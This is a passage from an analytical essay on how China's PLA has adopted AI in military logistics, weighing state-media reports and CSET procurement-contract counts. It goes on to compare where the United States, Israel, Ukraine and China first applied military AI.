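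The PLA created the Joint Logistics Support Force on 13 September 2016. Its base in Wuhan directs five centres. *书写新时代联战联保的强军答卷* (高 and 于, 2026), an anniversary article from the state news agency Xinhua, lists them as Wuxi, Guilin, Xining, Shenyang and Zhengzhou. Each centre supports one of the five theatre commands, the regional headquarters that would run a war. The centres have fuel and ammunition depots, hospitals, pipelines and transport units. They supply the general items that every service uses, while the army, navy, air force and Rocket Force still look after their own specialized equipment.

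The Joint Logistics Support Force gained a clearer place in the hierarchy in April 2024, when Xi broke up the Strategic Support Force. The official announcement, quoted by the China Aerospace Studies Institute, lists four services and four "arms". The Joint Logistics Support Force is one of the arms, which gives it the same formal standing as the aerospace, cyberspace and information support forces. Jamestown's *A Disturbance in the Force* adds that all four arms answer directly to the Central Military Commission, and EurAsian Times (2026) places them just below the theatre commands in rank.

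### Knowing what is in stock

The most detailed account in English is Defense One's *Inside China’s nascent, AI-powered military logistics system*, by Peter W. Singer of the think tank New America. Singer first describes the PLA's efforts to track its stocks continuously instead of relying on periodic reports from units. Vehicles and generators are to send data on their condition automatically, and every important item is to have its own code.

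The shared warehouses are the clearest example. Units used to take their own tents, generators and office equipment to each exercise, but can now borrow them on arrival. By late 2024 the prototype warehouses held more than 100,000 items and had processed nearly 80,000 loans. Units going to training bases in Xinjiang can order tents, camouflage nets and oxygen machines in advance. In Liaoyang, in north-eastern China, each item has a QR code, and units can search the stock online.

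The loans are good evidence that troops use the warehouses, but they are no evidence of AI, since public libraries lend books with much the same technology. If each loan covered a single item, there was less than one loan per item, and it isn't clear over what period.

Fuel is harder to track because it can't be barcoded. The PLA's Military Oil Internet-of-Things Platform uses networked sensors to measure the condition of storage tanks and the amount of fuel in them. Staff used to check the tanks at intervals, but the sensors now upload readings automatically, and commanders can follow the fuel from its arrival at the depot until a unit collects it. Official coverage presents the platform as part of a five-year programme to computerize warehouses, but the number of connected depots is unknown.

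Neither Defense One nor The Strategist's *China’s military AI logistics* (2026) describes a model in the platform that predicts when a depot will run out of supplies during an exercise, or one that spots losses that don't match the recorded deliveries. The Strategist covers the platform in an article on military AI but mentions only its sensors. AI could add both functions, and spotting losses would be useful in a logistics system with a history of embezzlement.

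A navy unit has built a fuel system that probably contains some AI. *海军某部依靠数字赋能打通油料保障难点堵点* (王 and 孙, 2026), a PLA Daily report on how the unit cleared its fuel bottlenecks, describes filling stations that recognize a vehicle's model and number plate, select the right fuel and record the amount. Identifying a vehicle from an image normally requires machine learning. A stock inspection that used to take a day now takes little more than ten minutes. The unit's leaders next want to explore predicting how much fuel it will need, which would matter more in a war.

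Image recognition may also help to guard military property. A unit of the Xining centre looks after scattered reserve sites in Gansu province, some of them more than 100 kilometres from the duty officer. Cameras raise an alarm when someone breaks in or encroaches on the land, according to *多样化巡查手段，让储备坐落管护搭上信息化快车* (沈, 赵 and 王, 2026), an account from the Force's own media. The unit also compares satellite images each month and sends staff to check any changes. The software might have learned to recognize new buildings, or it might only compare pixels.

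Sensors also miss faults. In September 2026 the PLA Daily praised Yin Xinbo, a sergeant at one of the Force's fuel depots, for finding faults by smell, sound and touch. Yin once heard a worn bearing in a pump while the instruments showed nothing wrong, and another time felt resistance in a valve that had set off no alarm. *油料老兵的“三板斧”* ("A fuel veteran's three tricks") (陈 and 陈, 2026) presents this as a story about dedication, but the story also suggests that this depot's instruments could not yet reliably detect early faults. A model trained on their readings would have missed the same faults.

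The Strategist also reports that China's armed forces are applying AI to predictive maintenance. It names no unit or system, so this work can't be compared with the American helicopter project, which had a delivery date in March 2019.

### Matching orders to stores and transport

The PLA wants AI to do much of the next step, deciding which depot should fill an order and how the goods should travel. Defense One's main example is Xueyu, a delivery app that field units in Tibet have tested. A unit orders through the app, and a central platform combines its order with those of other units and distributes the supplies under a common plan.

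Singer discusses Xueyu under AI scheduling, but nothing in his description of the app requires machine learning. If four border posts need vegetables in the same week and order separately, four half-empty trucks may drive up the same valley. The app can combine the orders, send one full truck and serve the post with the least food first. A database can combine the orders, a programmer can write the priority rules by hand, and ordinary mathematical optimization may find the best route. AI would help more with predicting orders before the posts send them, or judging which road the snow will close.

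The trial may be several years old. *New APP developed to boost fresh food supply for plateau troops* (2021) quotes a defence ministry spokesman on a new app and pilot projects for food supply in Lhasa, Shigatse and other parts of Tibet. That app could be the same one or an earlier one.

Chinese media describe larger systems in less detail. *我军联勤保障力量构建全域通达精准高效新格局* (于 and 魏, 2026), a PLA Daily article for the Force's tenth anniversary, reports that the armed forces now share transport data and plan large movements in much less time, but it doesn't say how much less. It also describes automated warehouses that run on "intelligent systems", where people still check the results. According to 高 and 于, one such warehouse can send out hundreds of tonnes of supplies at the push of a button. Commercial warehouses do this without AI, using conveyor belts, scanners and fixed rules.

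Military supply can get faster without AI. A navy airfield now sends spare parts to distant exercises more quickly because its staff pack them in standard boxes, one set per mission, and borrow parts from nearby units that fly the same aircraft. 祝 and 王 (2026), in *官兵跨区域保障“拎包就走”，海军某场站探索航材物资筹措新模式* (another PLA Daily report), mention a database for tracking the boxes but no AI.

A military system described as "smart" does not necessarily use AI. The PLA Daily compared a brigade's warehouse system to a "smart steward", but the system consisted of radio tags, item codes, a repair manual and warnings when stocks ran low. Takshashila (2026), an Indian research institution, pointed out that no AI was running the warehouse.

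AI scheduling across the whole PLA would need compatible records from every service. Guidance mentioned by Defense One still called for building a common supply database, with standard lists and rules, years after the Jinan trial exposed the problem. The Army War College's *From Kitchen to Combat Power* describes decentralized logistics as a bottleneck when units from different services join under one command. The PLA may have good planning software in some places, but it probably can't yet plan for all the services with one model.

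### Delivery by drone and ground vehicle

Drones are most useful where trucks can't go. At Motuo in Tibet, soldiers used to carry food on foot to four frontier posts that landslides and heavy snow often cut off. State television reported that the army had begun supplying the posts with ten drones, according to CCAS, an Indian research group that follows Chinese media. The drones use satellite positioning to take off, cruise, land and drop their loads automatically.

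An ordinary autopilot can do all of that if the route is known in advance. AI would matter if an enemy jammed the satellite signal, as happens in Ukraine, or if shellfire forced a drone to choose a new landing place. The reports from Motuo don't mention drones that can navigate through jamming or choose a new landing place themselves.

On the ground, the PLA has shown the Mule-200, a tracked vehicle that carries ammunition alongside soldiers on foot. The Zhengzhou centre has trained with unmanned loaders, excavators and demolition robots. China Military Online's *Intelligent Equipment in Engineering Support Training* (2026) presents this as "exploring" their use. In a medical drill that 高 and 于 describe, a drone looked for casualties, a four-legged robot brought first-aid supplies and a tracked vehicle carried the casualties away. A person may still steer an unmanned machine by remote control,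 and the reports rarely make clear which machines can navigate on their own.

| System | AI in the published descriptions | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Shared warehouses | None | Prototypes, in real use |
| Fuel-monitoring platform | None | Part of a five-year programme |
| Navy unit's fuel system | Probably vehicle recognition | In use at one unit |
| Monitoring of reserve sites | Possibly image recognition | In use at one unit |
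| Xueyu ordering app | None needed | Trial |
| Demand forecasts and scheduling | Yes | In development, with tests in exercises |
| Motuo supply drones | None beyond automatic flight | In use on mountain routes |
| Unmanned ground vehicles | Unclear | Mostly exercises |

### The part played by delivery companies

China's commercial logistics firms already had much of what the PLA wanted. In 2017 the air force's logistics department signed a five-year agreement with several of them, covering transport, warehouses, procurement, information sharing and research. JD Logistics, the delivery arm of a large online retailer, said in 2021 that it handled more than 60 per cent of the orders on the PLA's online procurement mall. It was also helping to label supplies with codes so that the PLA could track their quality and maintenance. Two other firms, SF and Deppon, can provide heavy freight and refrigerated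 transport, with far more capacity than the military's own trucks.

JD's figure covers only one online mall and excludes fuel, ammunition and anything else the PLA buys elsewhere. The air force's agreement would have expired in 2022 unless renewed. But the PLA's use of civilian logistics extends beyond a few contracts. According to the Army War College's *Sustaining the Vanguard*, the Joint Logistics Support Force works with provincial governments to reserve civilian cold storage and refrigerated trucks, and can bring them into the military supply system.

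AI may well enter Chinese military logistics through these companies, whose business depends on forecasting orders and planning routes. The PLA would then be using AI without having developed or bought a military system. It would also depend on software designed for civilian deliveries, not for deliveries under fire. Public accounts don't show how much of the companies' planning software handles military orders.

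Outsourcing also carries the older risk of corruption. Luce and Richter count at least 17 senior logistics officials charged with corruption by September 2016, and they describe bribery, hidden subcontracting and bid collusion in China's civilian logistics industry. Even a good model will produce wrong forecasts from false delivery records.

### Why Taiwan makes supply a combat problem

China could supply a war on its own territory largely by road and rail. In an invasion of Taiwan, all ammunition, fuel, blood and other supplies would have to cross the strait by ship or aircraft while the defenders attacked ships, ports and airfields. Singer notes that PLA planners have treated this as a central problem for two decades. *China Accelerates Modernization* (2025) reports that the PLA has also found shortcomings in how it supplies its tactical units, partly by watching Russia's war in Ukraine.

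Suppose the next ship to a landing area has room for one more load. The software predicts that a brigade in the north will run out of shells within 12 hours, so it recommends sending shells and leaving a southern brigade's fuel until the next day. But the southern brigade has been moving more than its last report showed, and its vehicles run out of fuel that night. Although the software doesn't choose any targets, its mistake determines which brigade can keep fighting.

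Goldfarb and Lindsay's case for AI in logistics rested on orderly peacetime data, so it is weaker for a landing, when reports would arrive late or not at all. The PLA has not fought a major war since 1979, and its consumption of supplies in exercises would be a poor guide to what it would need. The enemy would also try to make the data worse. Wang and colleagues found that many PLA decision-makers are starting to recognize how hard it will be to integrate AI, and they warn that integration might create weaknesses an adversary could exploit. Defense One describes the shared platforms and data hubs as key targets in a war.

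According to The Strategist, American planners accept higher peacetime costs in exchange for dispersed stocks, hardened communications and less reliance on commercial networks near the front. China's approach should be cheaper and more efficient until someone attacks it. After an attack, a system that pools everyone's stocks could redirect supplies around a wrecked port, or one broken link could leave many units without orders at once. The public evidence doesn't show which is more likely.

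The PLA's use of commercial partners also endangers civilians. McCauley warned that when the PLA relies on civilian transport, an opponent may struggle to tell military forces from civilians. For example, a refrigerated truck could be carrying food for either soldiers or a supermarket.

Many uses of AI in logistics would still carry little risk. If a program miscounts the tents in Liaoyang, some soldiers will be uncomfortable for a night. The risk depends on which supplies the software handles, whether anyone can correct a mistake in time and whether fighting is going on, so we can't judge how risky a system is just from knowing that it is used for logistics.

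### How far to trust PLA media

Nearly all of this evidence, including most of the English-language coverage, originated in China's state and military media. Defense One's article relies heavily on the People's Daily and the PLA Daily. The Strategist described many of the same systems six months later, so its article adds little independent confirmation.

PLA reporters write partly to encourage the troops and to give units credit. They seldom name the unit, which makes their claims almost impossible to check. Many of their articles follow the same pattern, in which soldiers struggle with an old problem, a new system solves it and the leaders promise further progress. The navy's fuel system, for example, reportedly cut response times from hours to minutes, but the reporting omits its cost, its errors and what happens when the network fails. Two of the broadest accounts, one by 高 and 于 and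 the other by 于 and 魏, also marked the Force's tenth anniversary, which made them unlikely to list failures.

The reports are fairly good evidence that a tool exists, especially when they include mundane details such as how a depot tags its stock. Their descriptions of past problems are also credible, although a reporter may exaggerate the problems to make the new system look better. The promises at the end are often the most informative part, because a unit that intends to explore fuel forecasting next year presumably doesn't have it now. Claims about speed and efficiency deserve the least trust. No outside army has seen these systems at work the way NATO troops saw Delta in Estonia.

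The PLA, like other armed forces, has more reason to hide its combat software than its logistics software, so frequent coverage of logistics does not show that it came first or receives the most AI. The PLA's published contracts are a better, though incomplete, guide to how much of its AI goes to logistics.

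## Do China's purchases show that logistics came first?

China's published contracts do not show that logistics came first. In the earliest broad count of the PLA's AI contracts, which covers eight months of 2020, maintenance and logistics made up 11 per cent of the total, while drones and other intelligent vehicles made up 35 per cent. Logistics is much less prominent in these contracts than in the PLA's newspapers. But the count doesn't show which kind of AI the PLA used first, and the split between support and combat depends on which category includes intelligence analysis.

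### From 18,354 contracts to 343

Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy (2021) made the count in *Harnessed Lightning*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They collected 66,207 procurement notices that PLA units, military institutes and state-owned defence companies published between 30 March and 1 December 2020. Most were requests, inquiries and amendments, but 21,086 were contract awards for equipment or software. Of these, 18,354 were public and gave details such as the buyer and the product.

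To find the AI contracts, they searched contract names for 14 keywords, such as "algorithm", "unmanned", "prediction" and "intelligent", and got 523 results. They read these and removed 180 that had no clear connection to AI. The Chinese word for "learning", for example, had matched contracts for military education as well as machine learning. They sorted the remaining 343 contracts, 1.9 per cent of the public awards, by use.

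| Use | Contracts | Share of the 343 |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent and autonomous vehicles | 121 | 35% |
| Intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance | 63 | 18% |
| Predictive maintenance and logistics | 38 | 11% |
| Information and electronic warfare | 29 | 8% |
| Simulation and training | 22 | 6% |
| Command and control | 15 | 4% |
| Automated target recognition | 14 | 4% |
| Other (by subtraction) | 41 | 12% |

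Training is support work too, so support comes to 60 contracts, or 17 per cent. Some of the training contracts may not belong in this group, because they paid for war games that officers can also use to test combat plans. Even if every contract under "other" were for support, the total would be 101, still fewer than the contracts for vehicles.

The study's summaries don't reflect these numbers well. CSET's key findings list intelligence analysis and predictive maintenance before vehicles and give no counts, so a reader could easily conclude that the PLA was mostly buying software for desk work. The study's conclusion says a plurality of the contracts concerned information operations and the electromagnetic spectrum, but only 29 did.

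### What the PLA was buying

The maintenance contracts include buyers and dates, which are missing from the official coverage of logistics. In November 2020 the Ground Force and the Strategic Support Force, which then handled space, cyber and information warfare, awarded predictive-maintenance contracts to Wego and Sucheon Technologies. Wego makes medical devices and fault-diagnosis equipment. Sucheon uses AI to recognize mechanical noise, roughly what the fuel sergeant Yin Xinbo did by ear. The Ground Force also spent $275,000 on a networked "intelligent packaging system" for bullets. CASC, a state-owned space company, paid $800,000 for each of two automatic test systems for satellites.

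The PLA was therefore paying for predictive maintenance by late 2020, about 20 months after the Pentagon's AI center delivered its first model for the Black Hawk helicopter. But an award only starts the work, and the notices don't show whether or when mechanics came to rely on the result.

The 121 vehicle contracts covered a wide range of items, and not all were for combat. The Ground Force ordered "drone swarm targets" for about $900,000, and other buyers wanted parts for swarms, such as collision sensors and software to manage a group of drones. But the Ground Force also ordered a self-driving tanker truck, and the Strategic Support Force bought drones for use around Lhasa, where it had been experimenting with resupplying troops by air. Five contracts were for underwater vehicles, and at least four were for satellites that can adjust their own orbits or approach other spacecraft. Fedasiuk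 and colleagues also put some munitions research in this category, including a project on how deeply projectiles penetrate.

Few of the public contracts were for command or target recognition. In one command contract, the Ground Force hired the AI company 4Paradigm to build a model that would help battalion and company commanders make decisions. Several target-recognition contracts went to universities and institutes whose work was still at an early stage. Fedasiuk and colleagues think the most important command projects are probably secret.

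The Joint Logistics Support Force is missing from the study's list of the 12 leading buyers. CASC heads the list with 82 contracts, followed by the Strategic Support Force with 65, and the buyers at the bottom awarded three each. The Joint Logistics Support Force therefore seems to have awarded at most three public AI contracts, although official media present it as a center of smart logistics. It may have bought equipment through other organizations, and the services handle much of their own supply, but its absence is hard to reconcile with the idea that logistics came first.

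The contracts also point to a possible example of support work helping to produce a combat system. Anwise Global, a supplier founded in 2016, sells AI software that diagnoses soldering faults. It also advertises a program that uses data from simulations, tests and exercises to assess how effective weapons are. If the weapons program grew out of the soldering software, a support project would have contributed to a combat one. The PLA has given Anwise other AI contracts, but it isn't clear whether it bought the weapons program or whether the two products are related beyond having the same manufacturer.

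### How much weight the count can bear

"Intelligent" in a contract's name may not mean AI. Fedasiuk and colleagues note that nearly all the vehicle contracts use the word, but they could not tell whether machine learning was involved. They also counted automatic weather monitoring, "intelligent" power distribution and ready-made drones, which a person may fly by remote control. If half the vehicles contained no AI, removing them would raise the share of support work from 17 to only 21 per cent, and some of the "smart" warehouses would probably have to be removed too.

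The sorting was subjective too. To check it, the team gave Elicit, an AI research assistant, some of its labels and had it label the contracts itself. Elicit's labels matched the team's half the time at first, and 62 per cent of the time after a team member reviewed the disagreements and changed some labels. That much disagreement could easily reverse the order of maintenance, with 38 contracts, and information warfare, with 29. It is much less likely to erase vehicles' lead over maintenance, since at least 42 contracts would have to move from vehicles to maintenance.

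A count also gives the cheapest contract, a $1,300 alarm system, the same weight as the most expensive, a $3 million platform for managing drone data. Only 205 of the 343 notices gave a price, and the average was about $240,000. Fedasiuk and colleagues estimate that the PLA spends more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, which is about 1.9 per cent of its $86 billion equipment budget. Their estimate assumes that AI's share of the money is similar to its share of the contracts. The published prices add up to about $49 million, and the team thinks that the largest programmes are secret or otherwise missing from the data.

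The PLA classified roughly a quarter of all the notices as confidential or secret. It classified about one in eight contract award notices, but more than half of the notices setting out a requirement. These shares are approximate because the study gives several different totals for public notices. They are also minimums, since a sensitive project may never appear in a procurement database, even as a classified entry.

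If secrecy made the PLA half as likely to publish its other AI contracts as its support contracts, the true share of support would be about 10 per cent, not 17. However, the count understates support by leaving out any AI that delivery companies use for military orders, but it would take a great deal of such AI to make support the largest category.

The more serious problem is that the contracts come from eight months of 2020, when the PLA's AI programme was already well under way. China's defence white papers had first mentioned intelligentization in 2015, and the Wing Loong-1 combat drone had appeared in 2009. The contracts would look much the same whether the PLA had started with maintenance software in 2014 and then moved on to drones, or done the reverse.

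### Are intelligence and maintenance both "back-office tasks"?

A researcher who co-wrote the 2021 study has called intelligence analysis and maintenance "back-office tasks". On this reading, a good part of what the PLA bought was for low-risk work away from the fighting, and the claim that support came first looks much stronger. Intelligence and maintenance account for 101 contracts. Adding training brings the total to 123, just ahead of vehicles.

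Many of the intelligence contracts can fairly be described as "back office" work. The PLA bought software to process foreign-language documents, maps of the sea floor, ocean and climate models, and data on the positions of merchant ships. But the Strategic Support Force also bought a drone-borne system for measuring how fragments scatter, which would help assess strike damage. Sea-floor surveys can also support a search for submarines. The contract names seldom show who receives the results.

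The table below shows how much the choice matters. It counts maintenance, logistics and training as support, and electronic warfare, command and target recognition as combat. It leaves out the 41 "other" contracts. The vehicles could fit almost any category, so the last column counts them all as combat.

| Where intelligence goes | Support | Combat, without vehicles | Combat, with all vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
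| Its own category | 60 | 58 | 179 |
| With support | 123 | 58 | 179 |
| With combat | 60 | 121 | 242 |

With the vehicles excluded and intelligence counted separately, support and combat are almost equal. If intelligence is instead counted as either support or combat, that category leads the other by two to one.

The answer then depends on what the 121 vehicles were for. If intelligence is kept separate, support overtakes combat only if at least 60 of the vehicles were for support work, which seems unlikely given how many of the contracts describe swarms, reconnaissance or strike. If intelligence counts as support, so do surveillance drones and survey submarines, and 29 support vehicles would be enough, which is quite plausible. There is therefore some justification for saying that support made up the largest share of the PLA's public AI contracts in 2020, but only if intelligence counts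 as support, as the "back-office" label assumes.

### Award notices and requests from 2023 and 2024

CSET has since collected much larger sets of documents, but they don't continue the 2020 count. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, found 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. They focused on who supplies the PLA rather than what the contracts were for. Of the 15 organizations that won the most contracts, 11 were state-owned companies or research institutions with ties to the defence sector. Newer firms that report no state ownership also won 764 contracts.

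The contracts were still small. The 2,090 notices that gave a price totalled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000. The number of awards made from May to December rose from 1,039 in the first year to 1,249 in the second, an increase of 20 per cent, although McFaul and colleagues give it as 16 per cent.

Some of the apparent growth in the PLA's AI purchases since 2020, from about 43 awards a month to more than 150, must come from differences between the two studies. The later study used a language model as well as keywords to identify AI, and its definition includes AI chips, data collection and data labelling. It also leaves out medical systems, which are support work.

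*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines requests for proposals, in which the PLA describes something it wants and invites companies to bid. It identifies more than 9,000 AI-related requests from the same two years and studies those concerning command, communications, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting.

Many of these were for decision-support systems. At the highest level, the PLA wanted software that would follow major events in China and abroad and forecast how they might develop, drawing on news, social media and business data to predict unrest or political tension. It also wanted help planning responses to such events. Closer to the fighting, one system was to match intelligence from several sources according to a target's location, and another was to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Probasco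 and colleagues think these systems appeal to the PLA partly because it distrusts its officers' judgement.

Most of the targeting requests dealt with finding, identifying and tracking things, and a few with assessing damage after a strike. The PLA asked for software that could recognize ships by combining data from different sensors, pick out submarines from sonar recordings and see through camouflage on land. It also asked for algorithms to track satellites. Some of the requests that sound most alarming may involve no AI, or no plan to attack anything. The Chinese term for "target" can also mean any object that a sensor is supposed to detect, and an "algorithm" for tracking a satellite may be ordinary orbital mechanics.

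These requests are good evidence of what the PLA wants but much weaker evidence of what it has, because they don't show whether anyone built a working system or whether troops adopted it. Most had small budgets, and many allowed only three to six months, which suggests that the PLA was ordering prototypes.

The requests also cannot show whether the PLA has moved from support work to combat since 2020. The earlier study found only 15 contracts for command and 14 for target recognition, while the later one describes many such projects. But Probasco and colleagues did not count requests by task, because some were too vague and others covered several tasks. They also largely set aside autonomous vehicles, robotics, satellites, chips and training, though vehicles and training alone made up 42 per cent of the contracts in 2020. Logistics was outside their subject, so its near absence from their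 study is not evidence that the PLA has lost interest in it.

China's army is still interested in vehicles. The same three researchers also wrote an essay for *Foreign Affairs*, and The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* reports that the essay covers drone swarms and unmanned combat vehicles. Counting all 9,000 requests by task, and sorting the vehicles by what they carry or do, would test the support-first claim far better than anything CSET has published so far.

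### What PLA authors study and what units report

A March 2026 RAND review by Wang and colleagues adds evidence from PLA research and military news published between January 2024 and July 2025. They found far more studies of AI for weapon systems than for logistics, and the weapons studies covered every step of an attack, from identifying radar jamming to planning a missile's path. The PLA Daily also ran one or two articles a month on how AI could speed up attacks, some by officers in combat brigades.

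In reports of actual use, by contrast, units in several regions described using AI to manage logistics information, and many accounts covered education and simulated training. Wang and colleagues found only concepts, with no sign of a concrete application, for faster attack decisions and for groups of machines that work together. This is the best evidence from China for the claim that support uses came first, because it concerns what units do with AI rather than what researchers or buyers hope for.

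But Chinese media rarely cover weapons or tactics in as much depth as AI in logistics, and many of the "smart" warehouses may contain no AI. In January 2026, after the period the review covers, state television showed a concrete combat project, in which military researchers were still testing swarm software on real drones. It reported that one person could control more than 200 of them.

The research comparison is also lopsided. The 16 journals in the review include *Tactical Missile Technology* and *Acta Armamentarii*, which covers weapons engineering, but none devoted to logistics. Including a few logistics journals would probably narrow the gap but might not close it. For some articles, Wang and colleagues could read only the abstract or a summary.

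Researchers at the Joint Logistics Support Force's engineering university proposed using AI to adjust deliveries as a battle changes and to predict when equipment will fail. But they wrote in 2025 that AI could not yet optimize supply in this way, partly because the algorithms were not reliable enough. If they were right, the "smart" logistics systems that the PLA bought in 2020 probably contained fairly little AI that learns from data.

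This evidence doesn't show when the PLA began using AI regularly. The 2020 contracts are the oldest purchases in any of these studies, and they include maintenance, intelligence and combat projects. The area where China first used military AI will remain unknown unless an older record turns up, such as a dated account of a unit using image recognition on drone video or a depot relying on a model's forecasts.

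## Why did the four countries start in different places?

The United States, Israel and Ukraine probably all started in the same place, with intelligence analysis, and public sources don't show where China began. The three countries differed more in what they did next. The United States went from using AI for analysis to a documented use in a strike in a little under two years. Israel took about five years to extend its use to targeting, while Ukraine began both uses at almost the same time. The Pentagon also started a maintenance project within a year of Project Maven's first delivery, whereas Israel and Ukraine seem to have begun using AI for support work later. An explanation has to account for both the similar start and these later differences.

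| | United States | Israel | Ukraine | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probable first use of AI | Intelligence analysis | Intelligence analysis | Intelligence analysis, with targeting close behind | Unknown |
| Fighting at the time | Distant war against ISIS | Repeated clashes with Hamas | Russian invasion | None |
| Data in hand | Drone video | Intercepted messages and photographs | Soldiers' pictures on the Delta map | Exercises and domestic surveillance |
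| Who led | A Pentagon intelligence office | Unit 8200 | Volunteers, then an innovation centre | Possibly the Strategic Support Force |

### War and close threats

Being at war does not by itself explain why a country started with AI that helps it fight rather than AI for its depots and offices. The United States started with both during its war against ISIS. Maven's first algorithms reached analysts in December 2017, and the next year the JAIC chose helicopter engines as one of its first projects.

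Perhaps the Pentagon could practise using AI on engine maintenance because ISIS never threatened the United States itself. By that reasoning, China, which has had no recent war, should have focused on support work more than the other three countries, but in 2020 the PLA awarded three times as many AI contracts for vehicles as for maintenance and logistics. A possible war over Taiwan might count as a close threat, but planning for it could justify almost any purchase, so it doesn't explain why the PLA would buy one kind of AI before another.

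Ukraine is awkward for this explanation too, since it had been at war for ten years before Delta's developers added AI.

War seems to speed up adoption. An opinion article in The Jerusalem Post argues that the IDF adopts technology quickly in wartime, when bureaucratic barriers fall, and slowly in peacetime. Its example is the attack drones that hit Israeli civilians and bases during the war that began in 2023. The technology to stop them existed, but the IDF fielded it only after people had died. Another Jerusalem Post article describes Israeli developers adapting commercial drones and sensor software within days, and engineers driving prototypes to the front. Their work seems similar to that of Ukraine's volunteers, although Unit 8200 had built its targeting software years earlier.

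The gap between using AI for analysis and using it for targeting was shortest in Ukraine, longer in the United States and longest in Israel. Countries that were fighting harder when they began using AI generally had shorter gaps, but so did countries that began later, when the software was better. Israel was experimenting by 2014, the United States started in 2017 and Ukraine in 2024. Three countries are too few to separate the effect of war from the effect of better software.

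### The data each military already had

The Pentagon started with drone video, Israel with intercepted messages and Ukraine with pictures of Russian vehicles, as we would expect if militaries start where they have the most data. Horowitz argues in *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power* that the Chinese government's enormous stores of data about its own population won't train the algorithms that matter most in a war. American forces, by contrast, have fought for decades, which should have given them data for planning supply, assigning people and operating at the front.

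Chinese specialists also worry about this. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024), a review for Georgetown's CSET, covers 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and concentrates on the 59 that discussed obstacles. PLA officers and researchers wrote 20 of the 59, people in the defence industry wrote 16, and academics outside the PLA wrote 12. Most of the rest gave no affiliation. Open criticism of the PLA can damage a career, so Bresnick also treated a recommendation to develop something as a sign that the PLA needed to improve it. That inference is reasonable, but it may exaggerate the weaknesses, since researchers everywhere recommend more work in their own field.

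Several Chinese authors feared that the PLA had no combat data for training intelligent weapons. Exercises produce some data, but they lack the scale and intensity of a war, and simulations are slow and expensive. Even a war might not solve the problem, because confusion and enemy deception make it hard to label what the sensors recorded. The authors also complained about record-keeping. According to a paper from the Dalian Naval Academy, the military still writes some of its data on paper and rarely digitizes it, which introduces errors and keeps other units from using it.

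Besides their concerns about data, many Chinese authors thought AI was too unreliable for war, because people couldn't explain or predict its outputs and an enemy could fool it with specially altered inputs. They wanted common standards for data and algorithms, and pointed out that nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might face. Some worried that such weapons would hit civilians or friendly troops, or start a war by mistake. Most believed the United States was ahead. Authors at Tsinghua University described China's military AI as "still in its infancy", which Bresnick considers an overstatement.

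These are opinions, and many authors had no access to secret programmes. Censorship may also have removed the harshest criticism. The review's search terms paired AI with words such as "weapon", "deterrence" and "strategic stability", so an article about forecasting demand for spare parts would probably not have turned up. The review is good evidence that Chinese experts had doubts about AI in weapons, but it can't show whether they had fewer doubts about AI in logistics.

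A shortage of combat data should push the PLA towards work for which peacetime data are good enough. Logistics is an obvious candidate, and some authors recommended using equipment data to diagnose faults and predict maintenance needs. But the PLA can also use peacetime photographs to train a model to recognize destroyers. In testimony to a congressional commission, *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition*, Stokes (2024) suggests that image recognition from China's domestic surveillance probably helps the PLA analyse intelligence. The shortage is therefore a reason to delay automating command in combat, but not a clear reason to prioritize logistics over intelligence analysis.

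Data also explain the timing poorly. A military evidently needs data to begin using AI, but it can have data for years without beginning. Unit 8200 had more messages than it could read five years before the Targeting Directorate existed, and soldiers had been putting pictures on the Delta map for years before Avengers.

### Companies, cost and disruption

A military's relationship with technology companies doesn't seem to determine how it first uses AI, even though a military that works closely with companies might start with whatever they already sell. The United States and Israel both began with intelligence analysis, but they deal with companies in very different ways. The Pentagon relies on specialized offices such as the Defense Innovation Unit, which BESA Center's *Open Innovation in Defense* describes as intermediaries that run accelerators, issue contracts and invest in start-ups.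 In Israel, much of the connection between the military and companies comes from conscription. CSIS's *Sustaining Israel's Innovation Economy* explains that young people encounter advanced technology during their service and later turn what they learned into commercial products.

What the companies had to offer probably mattered more. In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, sets out adoption-capacity theory. He argues that a military needs enough money to buy or build a new technology and enough flexibility to change its recruiting, training and operations to suit it. The price depends on the hardware and on whether the technology has a commercial market, because commercial technology usually spreads faster. Change is hardest when it threatens its leaders' standing or what the force sees as its main task.

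Horowitz's favourite example is the aircraft carrier. Britain's Royal Navy invented it in 1918, but its admirals had made their careers in battleships and used the carrier's planes mainly to spot targets for the battleships' guns. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships, and they turned the carrier into a floating airfield that could attack without them.

In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), Horowitz applied the theory to AI. Training a model can require expensive computers, but running it takes much less computing power, so a trained model can spread like other software. He thought Maven was easy to adopt because its image recognition resembled the kind that tags holiday photos, and because it didn't threaten any high-status jobs. An air force run by fighter pilots would find a swarm of cheap drones much harder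 to accept. The US Navy, for example, chose to fund an unmanned tanker that refuels crewed jets instead of an armed drone based on the experimental X-47B.

The theory therefore predicts that militaries will start with software that has a commercial equivalent and helps people do jobs they already have. Maven fits, although Horowitz was writing after it had begun, but software that predicts engine failures fits equally well. The theory can explain why the Pentagon didn't start with swarms, but it doesn't predict whether intelligence or maintenance should come first, which is what the support-first claim is about. Horowitz expects most military AI to be in logistics, personnel and other work far from the fighting, but this is a forecast of how much AI will be used there, not of which uses will come first.

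Israel is a harder test of the theory. Yossi Sariel's reorganization around AI was very disruptive inside Unit 8200 but hardly disruptive for the air force, whose pilots got more targets and attacked them much as before. The theory fits if the pilots' standing matters most, but had the reform failed, one could have blamed the disruption inside Unit 8200 instead. Horowitz's point about labour is more convincing. He called Israel a classic case of a rich economy with more capital than labour, and such countries have good reason to buy software that saves people's time.

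Ukraine fits this explanation better. The volunteers who wrote Delta had no old way of working to protect, while Dzvin, the official system, got stuck in the bureaucracy. Cost may also explain why Ukraine adopted AI so late. A digital map runs on a cheap tablet, but training a recognition model takes computing power and specialists, and Ukraine was short of both.

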